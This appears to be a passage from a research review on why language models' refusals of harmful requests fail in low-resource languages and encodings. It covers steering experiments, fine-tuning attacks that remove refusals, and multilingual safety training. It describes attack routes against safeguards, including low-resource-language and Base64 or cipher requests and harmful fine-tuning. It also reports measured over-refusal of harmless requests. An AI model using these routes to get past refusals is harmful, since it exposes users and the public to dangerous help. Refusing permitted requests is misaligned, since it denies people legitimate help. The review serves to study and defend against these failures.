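*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) gives a different diagnosis. It extends PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tests the same three models. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. The table gives some of the results behind those averages. Each cell shows refusals of harmful requests, then of harmless ones.

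| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% / 0.4% | 97.9% / 2.0% | 92.7% / 0.4% |
| Hindi | 66.3% / 3.4% | 92.7% / 1.4% | 67.0% / 1.2% |
| Swahili | 22.9% / 9.0% | 86.2% / 1.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% |
| Burmese | 29.5% / 8.4% | 54.9% / 3.8% | 40.2% / 8.0% |
| Amharic | 4.4% / 5.4% | 72.7% / 14.4% | 9.8% / 7.0% |
| Yoruba | 43.5% / 39.8% | 66.6% / 30.4% | 20.8% / 9.8% |

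The averages hide large differences between models. Gemma still refused most harmful requests in Swahili and very few harmless ones. In Amharic and Yoruba, Qwen's refusals barely depended on whether the request was harmful.

Aziz and colleagues then calculated a single harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages combined and used it to score requests in all 23. They measured how well the scores separated harmful from harmless requests using AUC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, including several in which the models refused few harmful requests, and even the lowest values were far above chance.

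In low-resource languages, however, harmful requests scored lower overall. They still mostly scored higher than harmless requests in the same language, but many fell below the range in which the model tends to refuse.

As a made-up example, suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 6, and that this threshold works perfectly in English.

| Language | Scores of harmless requests | Scores of harmful requests | Refused |
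|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7, 8, 9, 10 | All four harmful |
| Language A | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 | None |
| Language B | 2, 4, 5, 7 | 3, 5.5, 6.5, 8 | Two harmful, one harmless |

In Language A, every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 1, as in English. Yet the model refuses none of the harmful requests, because they all score below the threshold of 6. With a threshold of 3.5, it would refuse all four and none of the harmless ones. In Language B, the harmful request scores higher in only 11 of the 16 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, an AUC of 0.69. No threshold can separate the two groups, which is the problem Wang and colleagues describe.

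A real model has no single fixed threshold, since refusals depend on more than one score. But Aziz and colleagues found something similar when they classified requests by score alone. Thresholds set on high-resource languages often worked badly in low-resource ones, especially for Qwen and Llama. Adjusting the thresholds using one or two harmful and harmless examples in the new language often improved them.

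The two diagnoses conflict less than they seem to. The silhouette score depends on distances in every dimension, so differences unrelated to harm can lower it. AUC depends only on positions along one direction. Two groups can therefore have a low silhouette score and still be easy to tell apart along the harmfulness direction. A downward shift along that direction would also put the unrefused requests between the harmful and harmless groups, where Wang and colleagues found them.

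### What happens when researchers add the direction

A low score and a missing refusal may occur together without one causing the other. To test whether the low score is the cause, researchers raise it by adding a multiple of the harmfulness direction to the model's activations as it runs, then see whether refusals return. The request and the weights stay the same. In Language A, adding 2.5 to every score would bring all four harmful requests above the threshold and leave the harmless ones below it. Adding 4 would also make the model refuse one harmless request.

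When Aziz and colleagues did this with real models, refusals in low-resource languages rose, and it took a larger addition to bring them to their peak than in high-resource languages. That fits the idea of a downward shift, because a request that starts with a lower score needs more added to reach the same level.

Most of those requests were machine translations, but a further test used IndoSafety, a set of harmful requests that native speakers wrote or edited in two varieties of Indonesian and three regional languages, including Javanese. Adding the direction to every request raised refusals from 6.0% to 71.5% for Qwen, from 14.9% to 92.7% for Gemma and from 16.2% to 62.4% for Llama. The direction from high-resource languages can therefore control refusals in these languages, even for requests about local subjects.

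In other languages, adding the English refusal direction restored only some of the refusals. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiments by Wang and colleagues on Qwen2.5-14B in three new languages: Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia). The table compares the effect of adding the English direction in these languages with the earlier result for Yoruba.

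| Model | Language | Harmful requests not refused | Not refused after adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Belarusian | 25% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Yoruba | 57% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Tajik | 92% | 43% |

Aziz and colleagues studied such leftover failures in more detail. As part of a repair they propose, a small classifier decides which requests are harmful, and the direction is added only to those. In the six low-resource languages, Gemma almost always refused flagged requests. Qwen and Llama still failed to refuse about a quarter of all harmful requests, even though the classifier had flagged them and the direction had been added. This share was highest for Qwen in Amharic, at 52%.

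Some of these failures may have occurred because the addition was too small. Others may be garbled or irrelevant text rather than harmful answers, because Aziz and colleagues told their judge to count such text as a non-refusal. They did not measure how much harmful help the remaining answers contained.

These experiments show that raising the score can cause a refusal, but not that a low score was why the model originally failed to refuse. Raising the score far enough can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Neither Ivanova's results nor the IndoSafety figures include harmless requests that received the same addition, so some of the restored refusals may have little to do with recognising harm.

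### Do the models really understand these requests?

Aziz and colleagues conclude that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. The title of their paper makes a stronger claim, that the failures are not failures of representation. The conclusion is better supported than the title, partly because a model may detect a harmful subject from a few familiar words without understanding the request.

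Their own data give some reason to suspect this. On Global-MMLU, a multilingual exam with four options per question, the three models answered 23% to 35% of questions correctly in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba before any intervention. Guessing would give about 25%. Gemma scored only 29% in Swahili, yet it refused 86% of harmful Swahili requests and 1% of harmless ones. Either Gemma can do more in Swahili than its exam score suggests, or it needs much less understanding to tell these harmful requests from harmless ones than to answer exam questions.

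The choice of harmless requests may have made them easier to separate from the harmful ones. In PolyRefuse, the harmful requests concern subjects such as weapons and fraud, while the harmless ones are everyday tasks. A model could separate "How do I build a bomb?" from "Suggest a recipe for soup" by subject alone.

Ifebi and colleagues used a stricter comparison, in which each harmless request copies the structure of a harmful one and replaces only the harmful phrases. For each language, they trained a simple classifier on the models' activations. It separated the two kinds of request well in most of the 18 languages, with an AUC of at least 0.85 in Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili and all the better-resourced languages. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell almost to chance in the models' later layers.

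Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so their different results for Yoruba are surprising. Aziz and colleagues separated harmful from harmless Yoruba requests well above chance using a direction taken from other languages, while classifiers trained on Yoruba itself did poorly in the other study. A likely reason is that those classifiers had to distinguish harmful requests from closely matched harmless ones. If so, part of what looks like knowledge of harm in Yoruba is knowledge of the request's subject. This is not certain, because the studies also took activations from different layers.

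Ifebi and colleagues conclude that refusals fail in two ways. In languages such as Hindi and Swahili, the models represent the harm, but the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the representation of harm itself breaks down. This is a sensible way to combine the two explanations, though the team did not test it by changing the models' activations. Across languages, the strengths of the harm and refusal signals were negatively correlated in Llama (−0.68) and Aya (−0.79) but positively correlated in Qwen (0.53), which is hard to reconcile with a single mechanism common to all three models.

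### Weak links to English in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions and then rewrote them in more natural, local terms. The researchers calculated the difference between harmful and harmless activations in each language and asked how much of the English difference it contained:

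retained share = (E · L) ÷ (E · E) × 100%

E is the harmful average minus the harmless average in English, and L is the same difference in the other language. The retained share is E · L divided by E · E. If E is (3, 4) and L is (1, 0), then E · L is 3, E · E is 25 and the share is 12%. The share is zero if L is at right angles to E, and negative if L points partly the opposite way.

Across Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the retained share was between −8% and 9% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and about 27% for Swahili in Llama. Local wording made no consistent difference. In Hausa and Twi, literal translations usually matched the English direction better than local versions did, but in Amharic the local version matched better for Qwen.

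Oppong and colleagues conclude that current multilingual safety is superficial, and that models may represent harmful ideas in these languages without connecting them to refusals. But some of the low figures may come from how they built the comparison. The harmless texts came from different collections in different languages. For example, the Twi texts came from a set of English–Twi translations, while the Hausa and Swahili texts came from a general collection of instructions. The difference between harmful and harmless texts in Twi therefore partly reflects the kind of text, and there is no reason to expect that part to match anything in English.

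The same problem affects another of their findings. Within each language, the differences for the literal and local versions pointed in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means exactly the same direction. They take this as a sign that the models treat the two versions as having the same meaning. But both calculations subtract the same harmless average, so anything unusual about the harmless texts would push both results the same way.

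Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that tokenization is a further complication. The models split Amharic into so many fragments that the activations may be distorted for reasons unrelated to harm or refusal. The main figures also come from a single layer, which is halfway through most of the models. In Ivanova's data, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one at the layer used for comparison, but closer to it in later layers.

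Most importantly, the four-language study measured associations without testing what causes a refusal. In Ivanova's Bashkir experiment, the Bashkir and English directions had a similarity of about −0.01 at the main layer, which by the reasoning of Oppong and colleagues would suggest that English safety training had no effect in Bashkir. But adding the English direction cut the share of harmful Bashkir requests that got past the model from 88% to 41%. The model can evidently refuse in Bashkir when the English signal is strong enough, even though harmful Bashkir requests barely produce that signal on their own.

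Refusal behaviour in the four-language study doesn't closely match the geometry either. Hausa had the weakest link to English overall, but the models gave standard refusal phrases a higher probability in Hausa (about 4%) than in any of the other three languages. In Swahili, where Llama had by far the strongest link, the average probability across the models was only about 0.2%. These figures cover a fixed list of phrases, so they miss refusals worded differently.

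One example in the paper also shows how hard it is to judge understanding. The main text cites Mistral's Swahili answer to a question about selling stolen goods as proof that the model "clearly understands the language and intent", but the note beside the answer records only a "limited understanding" of the question.

Still, the Bashkir and Tajik results support part of the pessimistic view. Directions calculated from those two languages had no reliable effect on refusals in any language Ivanova tested, including those two. A model therefore seems to learn Wang and colleagues' universal signal in languages where it already refuses fairly well. The signal can influence refusals in other languages, but those languages don't necessarily have a usable version of their own.

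### Does the same explanation apply to encodings?

No one has yet shown whether encoded requests get past refusals because the model represents the harm too weakly, or because it represents the harm but doesn't act on it. The most direct attempt to find out failed. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise harm from a model's activations for ordinary text, then applied it to the same requests in look-alike letters. Its results were almost perfect, but they noticed that it could be recognising the individual requests it was trained on. On new requests, its AUC dropped to between 0.62 and 0.81, depending on the model, which was lower than for ordinary text.

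They withdrew the result. The lower figures are weak evidence that the encoding damages the representation of harm, because there were only 100 requests of each kind. Request length alone can separate harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.65, so the classifier's lowest score is no better than counting characters. Zhang and colleagues did not try adding a harmfulness direction to see whether the models would refuse more selectively.

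*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested classifiers that monitor a model's activations. On five ciphers that the model could not decode, the classifiers did little better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.60. After the model learned to decode the ciphers, the AUC rose as high as 0.99, even though the classifiers were not retrained. A model that can read a cipher can thus represent harm in it much as it does in ordinary text. The experiment did not test whether the model then refuses.

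In models that can read Base64, Orgad and colleagues disabled parameters involved in writing harmful answers, rather than in recognizing harmful requests. The share of answers to Base64 requests that scored above 0.3 for harmfulness fell from about a fifth to 2% for Qwen2.5-14B and 3% for Qwen2.5-32B. The models therefore appear to use largely the same parameters to write a harmful answer whether the request is in Base64 or plain English. This makes it plausible that the two forms also share a harmfulness signal, but the signal could still be weaker for Base64, as it is for Swahili.

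## Can fine-tuning in one language weaken refusals in all of them?

Fine-tuning a released model on a small number of harmful examples in one language can weaken its refusals in many others. The effects of harmless examples are much harder to predict. The model may comply with more harmful requests in one language and fewer in another, or hardly change at all.

Some people fine-tune a model to remove its refusals. Others do it so the model will write better Danish or answer questions about their products, and they may never check whether it still refuses harmful requests.

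### Harmful examples in a single language

In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, on small sets of harmful examples in one language at a time. They then tested the models in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Italian, Russian and Tagalog. An answer counted as a violation only if two AI judges both labelled it harmful. Violations rose in all nine languages, while the models' scores on a multilingual exam stayed about the same.

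The table shows violation rates in three of the languages before and after training on English examples.

| Tested in | Qwen2-7B before | Qwen2-7B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 6.1% | 50.2% | 1.0% | 58.4% |
| Arabic | 3.4% | 42.5% | 0.3% | 55.2% |
| Bengali | 9.0% | 40.0% | 9.5% | 57.4% |

Bengali had the highest violation rate of the three languages before fine-tuning, but not after. Once the refusals are gone, the rate depends more on how well a model can write a harmful answer in the language, which may be why Qwen2's final rate was lower in Bengali than in Italian.

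### Why the damage spreads

Poppi and colleagues suspected that different languages rely on the same parameters for refusals. For each language, they identified the 20% of parameters whose changes during the harmful training contributed most to harmful answers, then measured how much these sets overlapped. Two sets of that size chosen at random would have 20% of their parameters in common.

After training on English examples, Qwen2's English set shared 90.5% with its Italian set, 71.4% with its Chinese set and 61.5% with its Arabic set. It shared only 36.2% with a set for harmless instructions in English. Llama's English set shared 98.9% with the sets for each of four other languages, but the overlaps were only 67% to 71% after training in French or Hindi.

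These percentages probably overstate how much of the overlap concerns safety. The harmful texts in the different languages were translations of one another, so their parameter sets could overlap because they covered the same subjects. The harmless instructions were about other subjects.

A better test is to confine the changes from fine-tuning to the shared parameters. When Poppi and colleagues did this with Qwen2, violation rates reached 20% to 32% in the five languages they report, compared with 40% to 51% after the full training. The shared parameters can therefore cause a little over half of the damage, in languages as different as English and Arabic.

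### Why freezing the shared parameters did not help

As a defence, Poppi and colleagues froze the shared parameters so that later training couldn't change them, but the harmful training changed other parameters instead. Those changes alone raised Qwen2's violation rates to between 16% and 31%, almost as high as before. A model apparently has more than one way to lose its refusals, and the paper calls these ways "alternative pathways".

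Later work supports this on newer models, though only with English requests. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, studied six models from four families. They found how far into each network they had to restore the original model's activations before refusals came back, then froze all the layers up to that point, including 40 of the 48 layers in one model. Deliberate harmful training still nearly eliminated refusals in all six. In Llama-3.1-8B, the damage had moved to the unfrozen layers.

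Freezing the layers did make the damage milder. A guard model rated fewer answers unsafe, and the share of answers it rated safe even though they contained no refusal rose from 7% to 30%. Most of these answers included a legal or ethical warning.

Freezing also helped when a few harmful examples accidentally got into otherwise useful training data. With a small share of such examples, Llama-3.1-8B still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, compared with 92% to 96% originally. The protection disappeared as the share grew. Freezing may therefore be worthwhile for a company that can't inspect every training example, but it won't stop someone who chooses the examples in order to remove refusals.

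### Harmless examples in nine languages

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, studied accidental damage on a much larger scale. They began with six small models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, two each from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. An AI model wrote 1,000 ordinary instructions and answers in English, and the researchers checked that none touched on safety. They had the set translated into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog.

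They fine-tuned each of the six models separately in each of the nine languages, for either one or three passes through the data, using three random seeds for each combination. Including the six originals and 27 models trained with gentler settings, there were 357 models in total.

Each model received the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a standard test set, in English and in the language it was fine-tuned in. Native speakers reviewed the translated requests and rewrote the faulty ones. Software translated the answers back into English, and an automatic judge decided whether the model had complied. The table gives compliance rates for the smallest model in each family, after one pass through the training data.

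| Model | Fine-tuned in | English requests: before | English requests: after | Requests in that language: before | Requests in that language: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% | 38.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
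| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% | 69.8% | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

Gemma-3-1B became less safe in all of these tests. Fine-tuning on harmless Hindi examples weakened its English refusals more than fine-tuning on harmless English examples did. After fine-tuning on the same Hindi examples, Llama-3.2-1B complied with more harmful requests in English but fewer in Hindi.

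Llama-3.2-3B, one of the larger models, complied more in English after fine-tuning in any of the nine languages. When it was tested in the language used for fine-tuning, its compliance rose only for English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish.

Gemma-3-4B's results were the most worrying for anyone who tests only in English. Its compliance with harmful English requests hardly changed after fine-tuning in English and generally fell after fine-tuning in other languages. But after fine-tuning on the Portuguese examples, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. A Brazilian developer who tested it only in English could easily have concluded that its refusals were intact.

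### When compliance fell

After fine-tuning, Qwen3-0.6B complied with fewer harmful requests in every language except Chinese, but this is weak evidence that it became safer. It also answered fewer harmless English requests, so Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the training damaged the model's general abilities. In a further test with five passes through the data, the models' compliance often fell to zero, apparently because they no longer worked properly.

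A rise in compliance can be misleading too. Before fine-tuning, the models usually complied less in other languages than in English, possibly because they were less fluent in them. Fine-tuning in Portuguese could make a model more fluent and therefore better able to answer harmful requests in Portuguese. The judge had no label for comprehension failures, and the harmless test requests were in English. Testing harmless requests in Portuguese would have shown whether Gemma-3-4B had lost refusals or gained fluency. A fourfold rise seems large for fluency alone, since Google already advertised the model as supporting Portuguese.

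### No consistent link to ability

Developers can't always spot accidental damage to refusals with the exams they already run, because the damage doesn't always come with a loss of general ability. Hawkins and colleagues gave every model a shortened version of MMLU, a widely used exam. Gemma-3-1B's compliance tended to rise along with its scores, and Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker link in the same direction. Llama-3.2-1B complied more as its scores fell. The other three models generally complied less while their scores rose or stayed level.

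A normal exam score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model still refuses harmful requests. But the exam was in English, so it could have missed changes in ability in the fine-tuning language.

The amount of text available in a language did not reliably predict the damage either. In the two one-billion-parameter models from the Gemma and Llama families, compliance in the fine-tuning language rose more for languages with more available text (correlations of 0.70 and 0.84). The other four models showed no statistically significant link. Nine languages are few for such a comparison, and the Irish results are especially uncertain because reviewers found that 17% of the Irish training examples they checked were inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language.

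The results also varied among larger models and under gentler training. After Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B in English and Hindi, the Llama model complied with more harmful English requests, while the Qwen models complied with fewer. With the gentler settings, compliance in Portuguese still rose from 17.7% to 42.5% for the Portuguese version of Gemma-3-1B.

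### How common is accidental damage?

Two studies of English fine-tuning give different impressions. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained small Llama and Mistral models on two popular sets of harmless instructions. In every case, the models complied with substantially more harmful requests after training. The size of the increase depended partly on the random seed, with otherwise identical Llama models complying with 73% to 82% of the requests.

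Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, and this did much less damage. New content or a new style of answer therefore seems to matter more than training itself. This could also be relevant to language adaptation, which introduces a lot of new material.

The paper describes the models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the versions that Meta and Mistral released without that training. If the researchers used those versions, some of the increase may come from the models learning to follow instructions, since they would have had few trained refusals to lose.

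Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, examined models that other people had fine-tuned and published. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored an average of 4.9 points lower than it on safety tests. But one of the eight was the version from before Meta's instruction training, which is not a fine-tuned descendant, and without it the average drop is about 3.1 points. The sample also includes models whose makers deliberately weakened refusals. A similar group based on Qwen3-1.7B showed no average drop.

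Vikhr-Instruct, one of the Llama models, was adapted to Russian and scored 6.2 points higher for safety than Meta's original. The tests were in English, so its safety in Russian is unknown. These figures suggest that serious accidental damage is a risk but far from certain, and that the average for a group of models doesn't reliably predict the result for any one of them.

### Shared refusals, unequal protection

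These results seem to contradict the language gaps in earlier sections. If languages share enough of the parameters behind refusals that fine-tuning in one language weakens refusals in all of them, we might expect refusals to work equally well in every language before the fine-tuning.

The activation experiments by Wang, Aziz and their colleagues suggest that it can, because languages share a refusal mechanism. Fine-tuning that damages this mechanism in one language would weaken refusals in all of them. Harmful requests also activate the mechanism more weakly in some languages, and repairing the damage would not correct that.

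Two further studies of models' internals support this. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for "safety neurons", small groups of parameters that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for answering harmless ones. Some of the safety neurons for other languages were also safety neurons for English, and models tended to be safer in languages that shared more of them with English.

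Disabling the shared neurons raised the average attack success rate outside English from 18.1% to 27.6% in Qwen3-8B and from 34.3% to 40.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. Disabling the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. Disabling all of a language's safety neurons raised the rates more, by 26 and 37 points averaged over all the languages including English, although Zhang, Xie and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable. So the neurons that a language does not share with English probably matter too.

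Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, traced connections between such neurons from layer to layer. They too found that models were safer in languages whose connections overlapped more with the English ones. They argue that harmful requests in languages other than English often fail to reach the shared pathways that lead to a refusal. Disabling those pathways raised the average attack success rate from 32.5% to 91.7% in Qwen3-8B and from 31.4% to 52.7% in Llama-3.1-8B.

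In Qwen, disabling all the pathways raised the rate to 82.7%, but disabling only the shared ones did more damage, which is hard to explain. The method may therefore be picking up something besides refusals, such as a general disturbance of the model.

The made-up model from earlier, which refuses any request with a harmfulness score above 6, can also show how a mechanism shared across languages weakens refusals more in some languages than in others. Suppose fine-tuning lowers its scores by the same amount in every language.

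| Language | Scores of four harmful requests | Refused at first | Refused after a drop of 1.5 | Refused after a drop of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8, 9, 10, 11 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Language C | 6.5, 7, 7.5, 8.5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Language D | 3, 4, 5, 6.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At first, the model refuses all four requests in both English and Language C, but its scores in Language C are only just high enough for it to refuse. A small drop in scores leaves the English refusals in place and removes most of those in Language C, while a large drop removes refusals in every language. Harmful fine-tuning resembles the large drop, and some harmless fine-tuning may resemble the small one.

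Measurements by Lee and colleagues fit the large drop fairly well. They trained a simple classifier on each original model's activations and applied it to the same model after harmful fine-tuning. Harmful requests still tended to score higher than harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.995, so the ability to tell them apart can evidently survive training that removes the refusals. But the scores had shifted so much that in 49 of 72 measurements the original threshold sorted at most 60% of requests correctly. Much of the ability to tell the two kinds apart comes from pretraining, since versions of the models without safety training separated them almost as well.

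Hawkins and colleagues found that fine-tuning made Llama-3.2-1B comply more in English and less in Hindi, which a uniform drop in refusals can't explain. Fine-tuning must also change how requests in a particular language affect the shared mechanism, or how well the model can answer in that language.

Layers also differ in importance between languages. In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) strengthened and weakened each layer of several models and measured how the number of safe responses changed in 18 languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 mattered in many of them, but layers 12 to 14 were especially important in Japanese and Korean. Training that mainly changes those later layers might therefore affect Japanese more than English, though they did not test this.

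### Adapting a model in good faith

Teaching an open-weight model a new language does not always weaken its refusals. Poppi and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that volunteers had adapted to Turkish. Its violation rate was 2.9% in Turkish and at most 7.4% in the five other languages they report. However, Lemofouet and colleagues describe work by Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) in which training aligned models on new or artificial languages weakened refusals even though all the data was harmless. They warn that people who adapt models to African languages could cause the same damage if they don't recheck safety afterwards.

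Checking the training data for harmful text isn't enough to prevent fine-tuning from weakening refusals. Li, Song and colleagues ranked ordinary multilingual examples by how likely they were to weaken refusals. The riskiest examples often involved fictional crimes, disasters or violence, but many contained nothing plainly unsafe.

Training four models only on the lowest-risk fifth of the data produced 61% fewer harmful answers on average than training on a random fifth. Scores for mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks stayed close to those of the original models or improved. The benefit depended on the data, with an average reduction of 82% for a collection already labelled "safe" but only 39% for a general multilingual collection. The main comparison leaves out the original models' harmful answers, so it is unclear how much damage remained after filtering.

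Another option is model merging, which combines the weights of the adapted model with those of the original. *BYOL* (2026), a project that adapts models to languages with little text, found that merging helped preserve the original model's English behaviour on tests of bias and toxicity. Its developers doubt that merging alone can make a model safe in several languages.

Developers need to test the finished model in the language they adapted it to, whatever method they choose. Hawkins and colleagues recommend testing in several languages and taking particular care with small models, whose refusals changed most. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also recommends testing after adaptation, including tests with mixed languages and changed scripts.

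A sensible minimum for a team adapting a model to Danish would be to give the original and adapted models the same harmful requests in Danish, English and any other language their users are likely to speak. Matched harmless requests would show whether a model that complies with fewer harmful requests has become better at recognising them or worse at answering requests in general. The team should also repeat the tests, and preferably the training with another random seed, because a single run may be unusually good or bad.

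Small teams may find even this difficult, since native speakers have to check the requests and a sample of the answers. Fraser and colleagues believe that most well-meaning developers don't know that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. A developer who doesn't know this has no reason to look for the damage, especially if the model still does well on its ordinary tasks and refuses harmful requests in English.

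## Can further training close the gap between languages?

Further training can close most of the gap. In the broadest experiment so far, it cut average compliance with harmful requests across 60 languages to between 1% and 3%, and most of the improvement carried over to languages not used in the training. But the models got worse at mathematics, and one of them began to refuse many harmless requests. The results also depend heavily on the training examples, and many languages have few suitable ones.

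### What safety datasets leave out

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, August 2026) examines 21 resources that cover Hausa, Swahili or French. It assesses each language's part of a dataset separately, because a dataset may list a dozen languages and cover some of them badly. The table shows, for each language, which kinds of harm have text that people originally wrote in that language.

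| Kind of harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harassment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-harm | No data | Adapted translations only | Yes |
| Extremism | No data | Partly | Translations only |
| Sexual content | Translations only | Adapted translations only | Yes |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated only | Yes | Translations only |

The amount of web text in a language doesn't fully explain these gaps. Swahili has original data on misinformation, which French lacks, because researchers collected posts around a particular election.

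Some of the existing data is hard to use. One Hausa dataset was announced but never released, and another has 300 Hausa requests online although its paper describes 986. Four of the Swahili datasets draw on the same pool of tweets. One collection used the same procedure to produce policy documents in Hausa and Swahili. The Swahili translations scored 93 for quality and the Hausa ones 66, below the collection's own minimum of 70, but both were released. A single annotator graded each part in the audit, so another might have judged some gaps differently.

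Much of the material is also in the wrong form for teaching refusals. Labelled tweets can train a classifier to recognise abuse, but safety fine-tuning needs requests paired with suitable answers. Most existing requests are also single messages. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2026 test of commercial models in which translated single requests mostly no longer drew harmful responses, while longer conversations in low-resource languages still did 42% to 71% of the time.

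### Getting harmful requests into other languages

Developers could translate the plentiful English training data, but a well-aligned language model is likely to refuse to translate, paraphrase or culturally adapt a harmful request. Ordinary translation software doesn't refuse, but it keeps the cultural references of the English text, so a request about an American extremist group is still about that group in Welsh.

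The template method behind MSafeTemp avoids most of these refusals because the model never has to translate a complete harmful request. For the training data, the researchers expanded 2,000 requests from WildGuardMix into 44 languages. They kept the HarmBench requests for testing.

For *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) had models write harmful requests directly in 12 European languages. They kept a request only if two guard models both classified it as unsafe. The dataset, RefusEU, has more than 4,000 requests per language, each with a refusal and a harmful answer for comparison. All 1,200 examples checked by hand had a valid refusal, but the requests are all synthetic and may differ from what people write.

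### Training on MSafeTemp

*How I Aligned Your Model* trained four small open-weight models in two stages. In the first, each model learned to imitate refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. General instruction data made up almost three quarters of that stage's training data.

The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For harmful requests, the better answer was a refusal. For harmless requests, the better answer was helpful and the worse answer was an unnecessary refusal.

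The table gives results, in per cent, on HarmBench requests in 60 languages. Each cell shows the rate before training, after the first stage and after both stages. Every language counts equally here, so the starting figures differ slightly from those given earlier.

| Model | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless twins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 |
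| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 |

The first stage produced most of the reduction in harmful compliance but made three of the four models refuse more harmless requests. The second stage reversed much of that increase in refusals, probably because most of its training data came from harmless requests (53,184 of the 58,272 pairs of answers for Apertus-8B).

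After the further training, both Apertus models were safer and more helpful. Olmo improved partly by refusing more requests of every kind. In Swahili, its harmful compliance fell from 20.3% to 1.0%, but its refusals of matched harmless requests rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. These figures may overstate the problem, since most of the over-refusals added in the first stage were partial or hedged answers rather than outright refusals.

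The training also reduced the models' general ability somewhat. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, their scores fell by 7 to 16 points, with Llama dropping from 84.0% to 68.5%. On the broader MMLU exam, Apertus-8B lost nothing and the others lost 5 to 8 points. The researchers suspect that the general instruction data partly caused the losses in mathematics, so a better mix might reduce them.

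Sixteen of the 60 test languages were absent from the safety training. The table compares average harmful compliance in those languages with the average in the trained ones, excluding English.

| Model | Trained languages: before → after | Untrained languages: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |

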